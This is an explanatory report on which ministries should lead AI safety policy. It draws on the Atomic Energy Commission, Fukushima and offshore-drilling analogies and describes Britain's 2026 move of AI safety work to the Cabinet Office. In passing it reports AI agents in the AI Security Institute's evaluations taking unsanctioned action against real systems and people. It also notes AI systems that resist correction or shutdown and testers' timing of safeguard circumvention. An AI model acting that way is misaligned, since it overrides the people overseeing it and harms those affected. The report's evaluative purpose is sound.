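# Which government ministries should lead AI safety policy, and whether non-technical leadership sustains it

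## What does it mean for a ministry to lead AI safety policy?

AI safety policy aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such harms include AI helping people build chemical or biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI systems that resist correction or shutdown. Governments have assigned this work to technology, industry, security and foreign ministries, and to the offices that serve the head of government. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, gave AI strategy and the state's AI testing body to the Cabinet Office. That October, the United States shifted the work towards its intelligence chief.

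The dispute over such moves is whether taking AI safety out of a technology department gives it more political weight, reduces its technical depth, or does both. Political weight is the ability to win money, legislation and leaders' time, and to get other ministries to comply. Technical depth is an organisation's ability to test AI systems, judge evidence about them and challenge developers' claims. A related concept, agenda persistence, is how long an issue keeps getting time, money and decisions after the event that drew attention to it.

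### What the work consists of

Officials who work on AI safety policy test models, write law, respond to incidents, negotiate abroad and fund research. They test a model by giving it set tasks to find out what it can do. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists what these tests usually cover: cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, the model's ability to act without human direction, and whether its safeguards hold.

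The legal work is at an early stage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models, among them the European Union, Britain, Japan and Kenya. It found that only 22 per cent of their provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and only two apply to the company that built the model.

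Incidents can begin inside the state's own laboratories. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute counted nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Technical bodies and heads of government both conduct diplomacy. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes an international network of testing institutes that planned its first meeting for San Francisco in November 2024, with experts from nine countries and the European Union. A different body may fund research. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme sat in a research agency separate from the testing institute.

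All this calls for engineers, legislative drafters, crisis staff, diplomats and grant managers, and few ministries employ all of them.

### Policy ownership and its parts

A ministry owns a policy when others recognise its responsibility and it has the power to draft policy, spend the budget and answer for the result. Ownership has at least six parts, which a government can hand out separately:

- drafting power, the right to write the bill or strategy on which other ministries then comment;
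- the budget;
- staff who understand the subject;
- legal duties, such as a statutory obligation to receive incident reports;
- a seat in cabinet;
- the right to convene, meaning the authority to call other ministries to a meeting and expect them to come.

In a hypothetical country, the Ministry of Digital Affairs has the testers, the budget and a legal duty to collect incident reports, while the Ministry of the Interior drafts security law, has a seat in cabinet and chairs the committee on emergencies. The testers find that a new model can guide an amateur through an attack on a water network. Digital Affairs can demonstrate the danger but cannot propose a rule or put the matter before cabinet. The interior minister can do both within days, but when the developer objects that the test was unrealistic, nobody in that ministry can judge the objection. Each ministry holds three of the six parts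 of leadership, so officials in both can truthfully claim to lead.

After Canada created a Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Geist pointed out in *Solomon's Choice* that the minister had the title but other departments also had roles in AI policy. The Industry portfolio had introduced the previous AI bill, Canadian Heritage handled copyright, and Public Safety, Justice and the Treasury Board were also involved. Geist predicted a drift into "shared responsibility", which he thinks often means long delays while officials protect their turf. *Hungary and AI* (2025) describes a period when neither the coordinating ministry nor a consultative AI Coalition had enough authority to enforce the national AI strategy. The government later appointed a commissioner who reports directly to the prime minister. The strategy covered AI in general, so Hungary's experience is evidence about coordination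 rather than safety.

### Which ministries might lead

A technology department is a ministry mainly responsible for digital, science or technology policy, usually including the growth of the technology industry. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) lists South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT and Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology as responsible for AI policy. Industry and commerce ministries deal with firms, trade and technical standards. The American and Japanese testing institutes both began under such ministries.

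Interior and security ministries have police, intelligence links and emergency powers. Finance ministries control money, and the financial supervisors linked to them already know how to inspect companies. For example, Schwab and colleagues found the strongest evaluation duties in the United Arab Emirates in a central bank guidance note, which calls for yearly outside reviews of AI suppliers' cybersecurity. Foreign ministries negotiate treaties and summit texts but usually have little power over domestic companies. The centre of government, such as the British Cabinet Office or the White House staff, serves the head of government and the cabinet. Its authority depends on the leader, and it can call in every other ministry.

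Several government bodies often work on AI at once. In China, according to *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a committee under the State Council brings ministries together, a science ministry funds research, a cyberspace regulator enforces data and security rules, and planning and industry bodies promote the technology. Japan's testing institute sat under the economy ministry in 2024, while *Sovereign Large Language Models* lists the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications as the authority for AI policy. Knowing which ministry leads may therefore tell us little about who does the work.

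### AI safety institutes and their hosts

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises government on their risks, whatever its official name. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced systems and no regulatory powers. Such an institute can therefore report that a model is dangerous but cannot forbid its release.

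An AI safety institute needs someone else to act on its findings, and the minister of its host department is usually the nearest person with drafting power or access to cabinet. The host can also influence the institute's pay, budget and list of risks worth testing. Government status probably helps institutes get access to models and information. Araujo and colleagues think that companies were readier to open their models to the institutes because refusal might bring stronger enforcement, and that institutes may have gained from sensitive information held by other agencies. A host with intelligence links or a credible threat of legislation should then be more useful than one without them, though this is an inference, not a measured effect. Araujo and colleagues also credit the early institutes with staying small, expert and free of complicated procedure, and a large ministry could erode those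 qualities.

One recent episode shows how a warning from a testing body can reach a national leader. The AI Security Institute (2026), by then part of the Cabinet Office, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the next day he quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute warned that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain of this. A technology secretary could also have passed on such a letter to the prime minister, so the episode does not show how much being in the Cabinet Office helped.

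### The case for weight and the case against moving

People who favour a senior ministry outside technology argue that it would have more influence across government. A technology department is often young and small, and its minister may lose budget fights and be unable to make larger ministries comply. A powerful minister, or one who works beside the head of government, has a better chance of succeeding. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* sets out the argument that a larger department under a strong minister could have more clout in budget negotiations. In ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, Mark Boost, head of the cloud company Civo, expected a minister with cabinet authority to break down barriers between departments. Dunlop opposes the British change in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, but accepts that the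 technology department struggled at first to exercise clout across government.

However, much of this testimony is not about safety. Boost discusses national AI infrastructure and the competitiveness of British firms, and Verdict's budget argument concerns science. A minister could gain a lot of political influence for AI and use all of it to speed up adoption.

The first argument against dispersal is about expertise. Dunlop, who writes for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, argues that a single department could consider AI together with other emerging technologies, infrastructure and the government's digital strategy. Dispersal separates these subjects, and staff spend time reorganising that they could have spent on policy. Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade* adds that a cabinet seat without resources and institutional foundations looks like "a bit of a sop".

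Opponents also fear that AI safety will take on a different meaning under a lead ministry, because ministries tend to interpret new problems in terms of their existing work. A security ministry may reduce it to crime and hostile attacks, and an industry ministry may reduce it to customers' confidence in products. Even a perfectly secure model could be unsafe. In the technical standards that Schwab and colleagues cite, a system is safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions, whereas security concerns protection against unauthorised access.

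The usual example is Britain, where the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) uses the change to illustrate that "safety" and "security" are not interchangeable. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, DSIT announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would add a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) judges that the mandate had shifted twice in fifteen months and that the new name took civil society's concerns out of scope.

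Whichever reading is right, the technology department (DSIT) made this change itself, seventeen months before it lost the institute. An issue can be redefined while it stays in the same ministry. If the Cabinet Office narrows the work further, it may be continuing a trend that began under DSIT.

Both sides could be right, since a move can increase political influence while reducing technical expertise. Much depends on what happens to the testers. If they move together and keep their budget and access to models, the objection about expertise mostly no longer applies. If they resign, the minister has a seat in cabinet but little reliable information to report there. The objection that the move changes how the issue is understood applies in either case, because even skilled testers can be given the wrong questions.

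### The ministry and the minister

Non-technical leadership means leadership by a ministry outside the technology department, whatever its minister studied. A Cabinet Office that employs machine-learning researchers therefore counts, while a technology department does not, even if its minister has never written code. A leader without a technical background can also rely on expert advisers. In September 2026, Jade Leung became vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This places a member of the testing body's leadership alongside the people who make strategy.

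Times Higher Education's *Editor’s note* (2026) goes further, arguing that the clout and aptitude of ministers matter more than how departments are organised. This is hard to test because prime ministers tend to change both in the same week. If an able minister is appointed to a new ministry, observers may credit the ministry with what the minister achieved.

### What to count

Weight, depth and persistence are abstract, but each leaves traces.

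| Quality | Observable indicators | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Political weight | Money for AI safety; the leader's meetings and committees on it; laws passed | Budgets that mix safety with other aims |
| Technical depth | Number of technical staff; published evaluations; access to models before release | Reports that rest on the work of people who have since left |
| Agenda persistence | Years of sustained funding; decisions taken after the first alarm has faded | Multi-year promises that a later budget can cancel |

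In late 2026, Britain showed several signs of giving AI policy political weight. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced an AI cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister, reported his calls to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. It also cited £500 million in new money for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but gave no separate figure for safety testing.

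Political scientists have a more general measure in WhoGov, a dataset of cabinet members that scores ministerial posts by prestige. According to the Nuffield Politics Research Centre's *WhoGov FAQ*, the scores do not vary between countries, so they can help show that some posts usually outrank others, but not whether one country's interior minister is stronger than another's.

A published evaluation is better evidence of depth than a job title. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which covered two years of testing, reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Only an organisation with skilled staff and repeated access to models could produce that measurement. Access to unreleased models is another sign of depth.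 Capacity's *The changing role of AI leaders as global priorities evolve* (2026) noted that the American testing centre at the Department of Commerce had such access in July 2026.

A ministry's persistence takes longest to observe. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues recorded funding of £100 million for the British institute until 2030 and $10 million for the American one for 2024/25. The British funding suggests a longer commitment, but it was still a plan, and only later budgets can show whether governments kept to it.

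### What evidence there is

A search of research preprints found no comparative study that tests, for AI, whether the choice of ministry affects weight, depth or persistence, though one may exist in a public administration journal. The closest work is a mapping by Schwab and colleagues, which compares legal provisions. It found that four in five of the governance bodies it covers have mandates older than general-purpose AI. Many governments seem to have added AI to the duties of existing bodies, so a simple comparison of countries would also pick up the effects of older institutions.

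An answer has to draw on weaker kinds of evidence. Before-and-after accounts of a single country show what changed when responsibility moved. Comparisons between countries show which arrangements go with stronger laws or better testing. Officials and companies can explain how a decision was made, though many of them have an interest in the outcome. Nuclear safety, climate change, pandemics and antimicrobial resistance have longer records, but they are only analogies to AI safety.

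The main problem with the accounts of AI itself is that AI changed ministries just as other events may have been drawing attention to it. Burnham told the parliamentary committee in November 2026 that the growth in the issue's salience since July had been "unbelievable". AI moved to the Cabinet Office during those months, but by his account AI-assisted cyber-attacks also multiplied, and one had probably helped to force services at the work and pensions ministry offline. Anyone who compared the number of the prime minister's meetings on AI before and after July would credit the new ministry with attention that the attacks may have produced.

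## Should the ministry that promotes AI also be responsible for its safety?

A technology department responsible for AI safety usually has to help the AI industry grow as well, and the two duties can conflict. Governments faced the same problem earlier with nuclear power and offshore oil, where the record covers decades and includes official inquiries. The comparison is limited because nuclear and offshore regulators could refuse a licence or permit, a power the first AI safety institutes did not have.

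### How the two duties come into conflict

Parliament, the finance ministry and the press judge a growth ministry on investment, jobs and new firms. These results can arrive while the minister is still in office to announce them. Safety work competes for the same money and staff. When it succeeds, it may delay or stop a product, and nobody can point to the accident it prevented. Officials therefore gain more from working on growth, and they have a reason to read unclear evidence about a risk in the industry's favour.

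The delay between neglect and harm makes this worse. A skipped inspection at a reactor, or a weak test of an AI model, may do no harm for years. By the time it does, the minister has left, the industry is larger and new rules cost more. The argument holds even if nobody is corrupt or indifferent to safety, as long as growth brings rewards now and the harm from neglect comes later, perhaps to somebody else.

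The argument for separating promotion from safety may not always hold. A ministry that believes one bad accident would ruin the industry has its own motive to prevent one. If failures come to light within months, the minister who neglected safety will still be in office to take the blame. The argument also assumes that a separate body would do better. That body would have a clearer duty, but it might have less money, fewer specialists and no minister who needs it to succeed.

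Across a broad set of American federal agencies, regulators with multiple purposes perform worse than others, but in some cases one combined agency can still do better than two separate ones.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 the US Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over regulation. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry, which was hard in a new field.

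The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974), in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, called the regulatory division of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) "weak and undernourished". Regulation received 3.8 per cent of the AEC's budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors in 1969 ($9 million of $239 million) and 14 per cent in 1974 ($54 million of $386 million). The division had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff and one laboratory, while the AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion in total.

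These figures also weaken the argument a little. Spending on regulation grew sixfold in five years, while the number of plants running, planned or under construction rose from 104 to 247. The AEC was already putting more money into safety, at a time of growing criticism, before it was split. Competition with promotion also doesn't explain every neglected duty. An internal AEC study found the protection of privately held nuclear material "entirely inadequate" to prevent theft, partly because the regulatory division gave more attention to reactor safety.

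President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The law divided the AEC between the NRC and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Both new agencies opened on 19 January 1975.

The new regulator's commissioners were no longer responsible for developing reactors, and they had more money. The Senate committee expected the regulator to have 1,923 staff in fiscal year 1975, compared with the 1,745 the AEC had already requested for the division. It expected an operating budget of $125.4 million, up from $54.4 million the year before. The senators also worried about the regulator's technical depth, because the original bill would have made it rely on the development agency's researchers or outside contractors for safety research. The committee gave it its own research staff and a guaranteed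 right to use the development agency's information and facilities.

Four years after the split, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. If a problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license an individual plant before anyone had solved it. The damaged reactor still had unresolved safety issues 13 months after it received its operating licence. The President's Commission quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

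The NRC's origins probably explain part of this, since nearly all its staff came from the AEC's regulatory division and would have brought their habits with them. But many of the faults the investigators listed had little to do with promotion, so separating it from regulation could not have cured them. The commissioners were unsure of their role, inspectors relied heavily on the industry's records, and hardly anyone studied how operators and machines worked together.

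Reform came largely after the accident. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a review of the agency's first five years, Congress's auditors at the GAO called for "more aggressive leadership". Ten years after the accident, the NRC reported that it had made substantial changes in response to the presidential commission and other studies. The Project On Government Oversight, a campaigning group, disagreed. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, it accused the NRC of leaving serious safety problems unrepaired for nearly twenty years.

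The NRC has also faced pressure to regulate less strictly. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues trace five decades of efforts to reform it, including what they call a "near-death experience" in the 1990s, the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order from President Trump. Separation may create some of this pressure, because a body with only a safety duty gets no credit for a plant that opens on time and so may ask for more proof than the risk warrants. Even so, the NRC survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s, as Wellock and Boyle describe, and it still regulates American reactors half a century after the split.

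### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan kept nuclear promotion and regulation in the same ministry for much longer. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was a division of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, according to the International Business Times. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the Japanese parliament created its first independent investigative commission.

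The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) interviewed 1,167 people and concluded that the accident was "manmade". NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcement to meet new earthquake guidelines, but left the operator, TEPCO, to act on its own initiative. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had done none of the required work on reactors 1 to 3. The regulators and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the plant could cut off all its electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but made no rule requiring it to.

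This closely fits the conflict-of-mandate argument. Each postponement saved the industry money immediately, but the harm came five years later. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it should control.

However, Japan also had a second regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, which worked for the cabinet rather than the industry ministry. Its position outside the promoting ministry made no visible difference, and the investigators held it responsible along with NISA for failing to develop basic safety requirements. In their formal conclusions, they blamed organisational and regulatory systems, but their chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in his preface that the fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture, including a reluctance to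 question authority. If he was right, the choice of ministry mattered less than the official conclusions imply.

In September 2012 a new Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The government attached it to the environment ministry, so the regulator no longer shared a minister with the officials who promote nuclear power. It is harder to tell whether the regulator's practice changed as much as its place in government. A decade later, International House of Japan's *10 year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) still listed safety regulation independent of politics and the operators among its subjects. Years without another such disaster would prove little, because accidents on this scale are rare under any regulator. Kurokawa had also complained that bureaucrats put their organisation's interests ahead of public safety, and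 officials can take that habit to a new ministry.

### The Minerals Management Service

The American government created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to oversee offshore drilling and collect royalties from oil companies. *Blame to go around*, in Safety+Health, quotes the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, which found that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight told Congress, in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, that officials had created MMS because another agency had buried royalty collection among its other work. In her view, MMS then did the same.

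A month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar decided to break up the Minerals Management Service (MMS). He thought its "three distinct and conflicting missions" had impeded its oversight, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). Bob Graham, who co-chaired the spill commission, agreed, and ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that he blamed a conflict inside the agency that had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety". By 2011 the department had separate bureaus for leasing and for safety and enforcement, and a different office collected revenue.

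The Regulatory Review reports that research by Christopher Carrigan of the Penn Program on Regulation challenges the belief that oversight suffered largely because MMS also managed revenue. The spill commission's findings also make it harder to link the agency's design to the blowout. In testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee, the commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also criticised the regulators for lacking expertise and resources, which a single-purpose agency may lack too. MMS clearly had conflicting mandates, as its organisation chart showed, but how much they contributed to the accident remains disputed.

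The reform kept all the new divisions in one department. Graham and his co-chairman, William Reilly, objected that the divisions still answered to the same undersecretary. Reilly told a hearing that even separate agencies would appear to have a conflict of interest as long as one department both collected the revenue and enforced safety, according to Government Executive's *Reorganization of Minerals Management Service raises doubts* (2010).

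In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order reuniting the two bureaus as a Marine Minerals Administration, to handle both leasing and safety (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Former investigators of offshore regulation warned that the merger could weaken oversight. Two days before the order, senior Democrats had asked Congress's auditors to examine the same risk (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether the merger will weaken oversight.

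### What combined bodies do better

The Interior Department's case for the merger is a recent official defence of combining development and safety. In *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, the department cites more than a decade of experience with separate bureaus and promises better coordination, more consistent decisions and less duplication. It also told Bloomberg Government that it would keep every existing protection (*US Seeks to Streamline Offshore Management in Regulator Overhaul*, 2026). Jim Noe, an energy lawyer at Holland & Knight, said that people had discussed reunification ever since the split and that the motive was efficiency, not pressure from the oil industry (Holland & Knight, *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge*, 2026).

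A combined ministry can also be better informed. Its officials meet companies every week and hear of new products early, and it can employ specialists whom a small safety body could not afford. The AEC had enormous laboratories, so the Senate committee insisted that the new regulator keep access to them. A department that runs computing programmes and funds AI research might notice a risky development before a separate inspector did.

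Working closely with an industry gives officials a chance to learn about it, but they still need staff who can understand what they learn and a reason to act on it. The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) dealt with oil companies constantly and still lacked technical expertise. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had the information it needed about tsunamis and did not act on it.

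There is a real risk that a government will underfund a separate safety body, but the offshore case is an imperfect example. Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, found that both bureaus had lost scores of staff by April 2026 and that the Trump administration planned further funding cuts for the merged agency. Because the bureau that leased out the seabed shrank along with the safety bureau, the losses do not show that separation made safety more vulnerable to cuts. Staff numbers at the NRC were due to rise after it became independent. A separate body's budget seems to depend on who controls its money and how much they care about its work, regardless of its formal place in government.

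### Applying the argument to AI

Yoshua Bengio is the most prominent AI researcher to have argued for separation. He was scientific director of the Mila institute in Quebec when he appeared before the industry and technology committee of Canada's House of Commons, which was studying Bill C-27. The bill, which contained an AI act and never became law, would have given the main role to the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

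According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Bengio thought it would be healthier if the regulator was not under any one ministry or "under a single mission", though he did not know how to arrange this well. He explained that the industry department's mission was economic growth through technology, while governing AI also involved harms, national security and foreign affairs.

Bengio's proposal goes further than the usual demand to take safety away from the growth ministry. A security ministry has a single mission too, so his reasoning also counts against simply moving safety from the industry ministry to the security ministry. But a regulator outside every ministry may have no minister to fight for its budget or take its findings to cabinet.

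Other witnesses made narrower versions of the same point. One told a Canadian House of Commons hearing that the bill was prone to regulatory capture because it made the industry department responsible for both promoting and regulating AI, without independent oversight. Another, whose evidence is also on openparliament.ca, saw a "natural tension" in keeping AI work inside the department and asked for an overseer with a stronger and more independent mandate. That change could keep the regulator in the department while protecting the independence of the person who ran it.

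Bengio also partly answered the objection about expertise. He told the committee that outside organisations, mostly American, were already developing ways to find out which AI systems are dangerous, and he thought it better to draw on them because government would need time (openparliament.ca). A regulator could then manage without the industry department's specialists, at least at first, but it would still need people who can tell a good test from a bad one. The Three Mile Island investigators criticised the NRC for depending on information it had not gathered itself, and an AI regulator could become dependent in the same way.

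People who would keep AI policy together, as Dunlop would in Britain, tend to emphasize coordination and experience and say less about conflicting duties. Barry Sookman, a Canadian lawyer, proposed a different arrangement in testimony in June 2026. In *AI regulation in Canada*, Sookman (2026) would regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology, and give authority to the bodies with the most experience, such as the financial supervisor for banks and Health Canada for medical applications. He also wanted laws that allow fast deployment.

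Sookman's plan best answers the concern that a new regulator would know too little, because a banking supervisor already understands how a faulty model could hurt a bank. But it does not justify having one ministry both promote and regulate AI, since it leaves most of the regulation to financial and medical regulators. It also does not clearly make any regulator responsible for finding dangers that exist before a bank or hospital uses a model, such as a general-purpose model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

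### Separate ministries, separate bodies and separate reporting lines

Governments can separate promotion and safety to different degrees. The weakest step is to give the safety staff their own line of command inside one organisation. The AEC tried this in 1961, when it placed development under a general manager and safety under a director of regulation. In 1963 it moved the two groups to different sites. Both still answered to the same commissioners, whose development work far outweighed regulation, and in 1973 the AEC asked for legal separation. MMS had a similar structure, with separate associate directors for offshore operations and revenue who both reported to the agency's director and deputy directors, according to a University of Vermont (2021) case study. In both agencies, the top officials still had to manage the conflict between the two roles.

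A separate body within one ministry has its own name, head and staff, but it reports to the same minister as the officials who promote the industry. NISA was set up this way and failed badly. The two offshore bureaus lasted about fifteen years, until a secretary reunited them by order. A testing institute inside a technology department is similarly vulnerable, because its minister can usually change its remit without asking parliament.

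These cases most strongly support a safety body outside the promoting ministry, provided it has statutory protection and its own budget and researchers. The NRC had those advantages and has survived several attempts to reform or abolish it. Three Mile Island still happened under its oversight, so independence allowed it to put safety first but didn't ensure that it would. The evidence is also biased, because governments ordered the Fukushima and Gulf inquiries after accidents under combined regulators, and nobody held an inquiry into combined regulators that had no accident. The cases can therefore show how the conflict between promotion and safety works, but not how often it leads to disaster.

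Moving AI safety work to a new department separates it from promotion only if the new department does not also promote AI. Britain's Cabinet Office, for example, now handles both AI adoption and safety testing, so the move out of the technology department did not separate them. A government that will not create an independent body could at least give the testers a budget line that the growth minister cannot divert and a legal right to publish their findings. Both measures would make it harder for a minister to postpone bad news as NISA did.

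## What happened when Britain moved AI safety out of its technology department?

The Cabinet Office took over Britain's AI safety work from DSIT, the technology department, in July 2026, but prime ministers had been closely involved in that work since 2023. Knowing how much attention AI safety already had under DSIT helps in judging what the move changed.

### The taskforce and the Bletchley summit

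Rishi Sunak created DSIT in 2023, and Dunlop thinks this sent a strong signal, at home and abroad, that science and technology were a priority. That year his government also set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, a group of researchers who studied the risks of the most advanced models. In its second progress report, the taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government" with a mission from the prime minister. It hired from outside the civil service, including Jade Leung from OpenAI, and worked with eleven partner organisations, some specialising in biosecurity, cybersecurity or deceptive behaviour by AI. It also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol establish Isambard-AI, a supercomputer on which it could run larger safety experiments.

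The taskforce prepared its first research results for the opening day of the AI Safety Summit, a British initiative that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That month he also announced the AI Safety Institute. According to Eastern Eye, many people doubted whether Britain needed such a body, and critics expected it to slow innovation or repeat work the companies already did. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government said it did not want to wait for AI's effects and then react. Sunak was still defending the idea in May 2026, when he argued in an interview carried in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies could not "mark their own homework".

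AI safety had the prime minister's personal attention, an international summit and a new public body within DSIT's first year. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

### The institute inside DSIT

The AI Security Institute was a research organisation within DSIT, but its leaders had links to other parts of the state. In June 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so one of the people who ran the tests could brief the prime minister directly.

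Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 16 June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a few organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

But DSIT never gave the institute legal powers. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether it would, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, repeated this policy in April 2026. Asked about compulsory safety assessments for dangerous systems, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said the institute's job was to build evidence to inform the government's decisions.

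### From Safety to Security

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He thought "Security" better described the institute's focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and was closer to what the public expected of such a body.

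Kyle told Onwurah that DSIT was dealing with bias and discrimination elsewhere, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (checks that an AI system is safe and works as its maker claims). This defence depended on DSIT continuing to exist, because the department then held both the security and the fairness work. The letter also listed the institute's security partners, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is part of the Ministry of Defence, and the National Cyber Security Centre.

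The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the technology industry, objected to the defence partnership. It saw the change as a move towards using advanced AI in the military and national security agencies, and warned that weaknesses in these models could endanger national security.

The institute continued to work on the risk of people losing control of AI after it was renamed. Kyle wrote that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government could not ignore this possibility. In November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister about AI that people might be unable to control. The evidence that the institute narrowed its mission is much stronger for social harms such as bias than for loss of control.

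### The break-up of DSIT

On 8 July 2026 the science secretary, Liz Kendall, and DSIT's top civil servant, Emran Mian, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about their department's work. The committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology* (2026) records follow-up questions on topics from research funding to phone theft. Two weeks after the hearing, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department.

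He divided its work among three parts of government:

- the business department took science and innovation, and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade;
- the culture department took telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds digital public services;
- the Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute.

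The UK government argued that technology and innovation were the basis of industry, culture and public services rather than separate sectors, so the work belonged in the departments responsible for those areas. It centralised AI because it saw an urgent need for the civil service to use it. The government listed the institute among the functions it was moving "to deliver this step change", and did not argue that AI would be safer as a result. Nor did it say at the time that the move was meant to give AI safety more political weight, although some people now describe it that way.

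Two days later Burnham launched the AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Patrick Vallance as the taskforce's chair. Vallance had been the government's chief scientific adviser during the COVID-19 pandemic and later a science minister at DSIT, so the Cabinet Office gained a senior scientist along with the work. The taskforce's stated model was the Vaccines Taskforce, an "empowered unit" that was clearly accountable to the prime minister.

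The new lines of responsibility were more complicated. Vallance reports directly to Burnham, but Narayan leads the taskforce, which reports to him and to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo. The taskforce is based in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as is another senior minister, Louise Haigh. If Vallance and Narayan disagree about a dangerous model, each could claim to speak for the taskforce.

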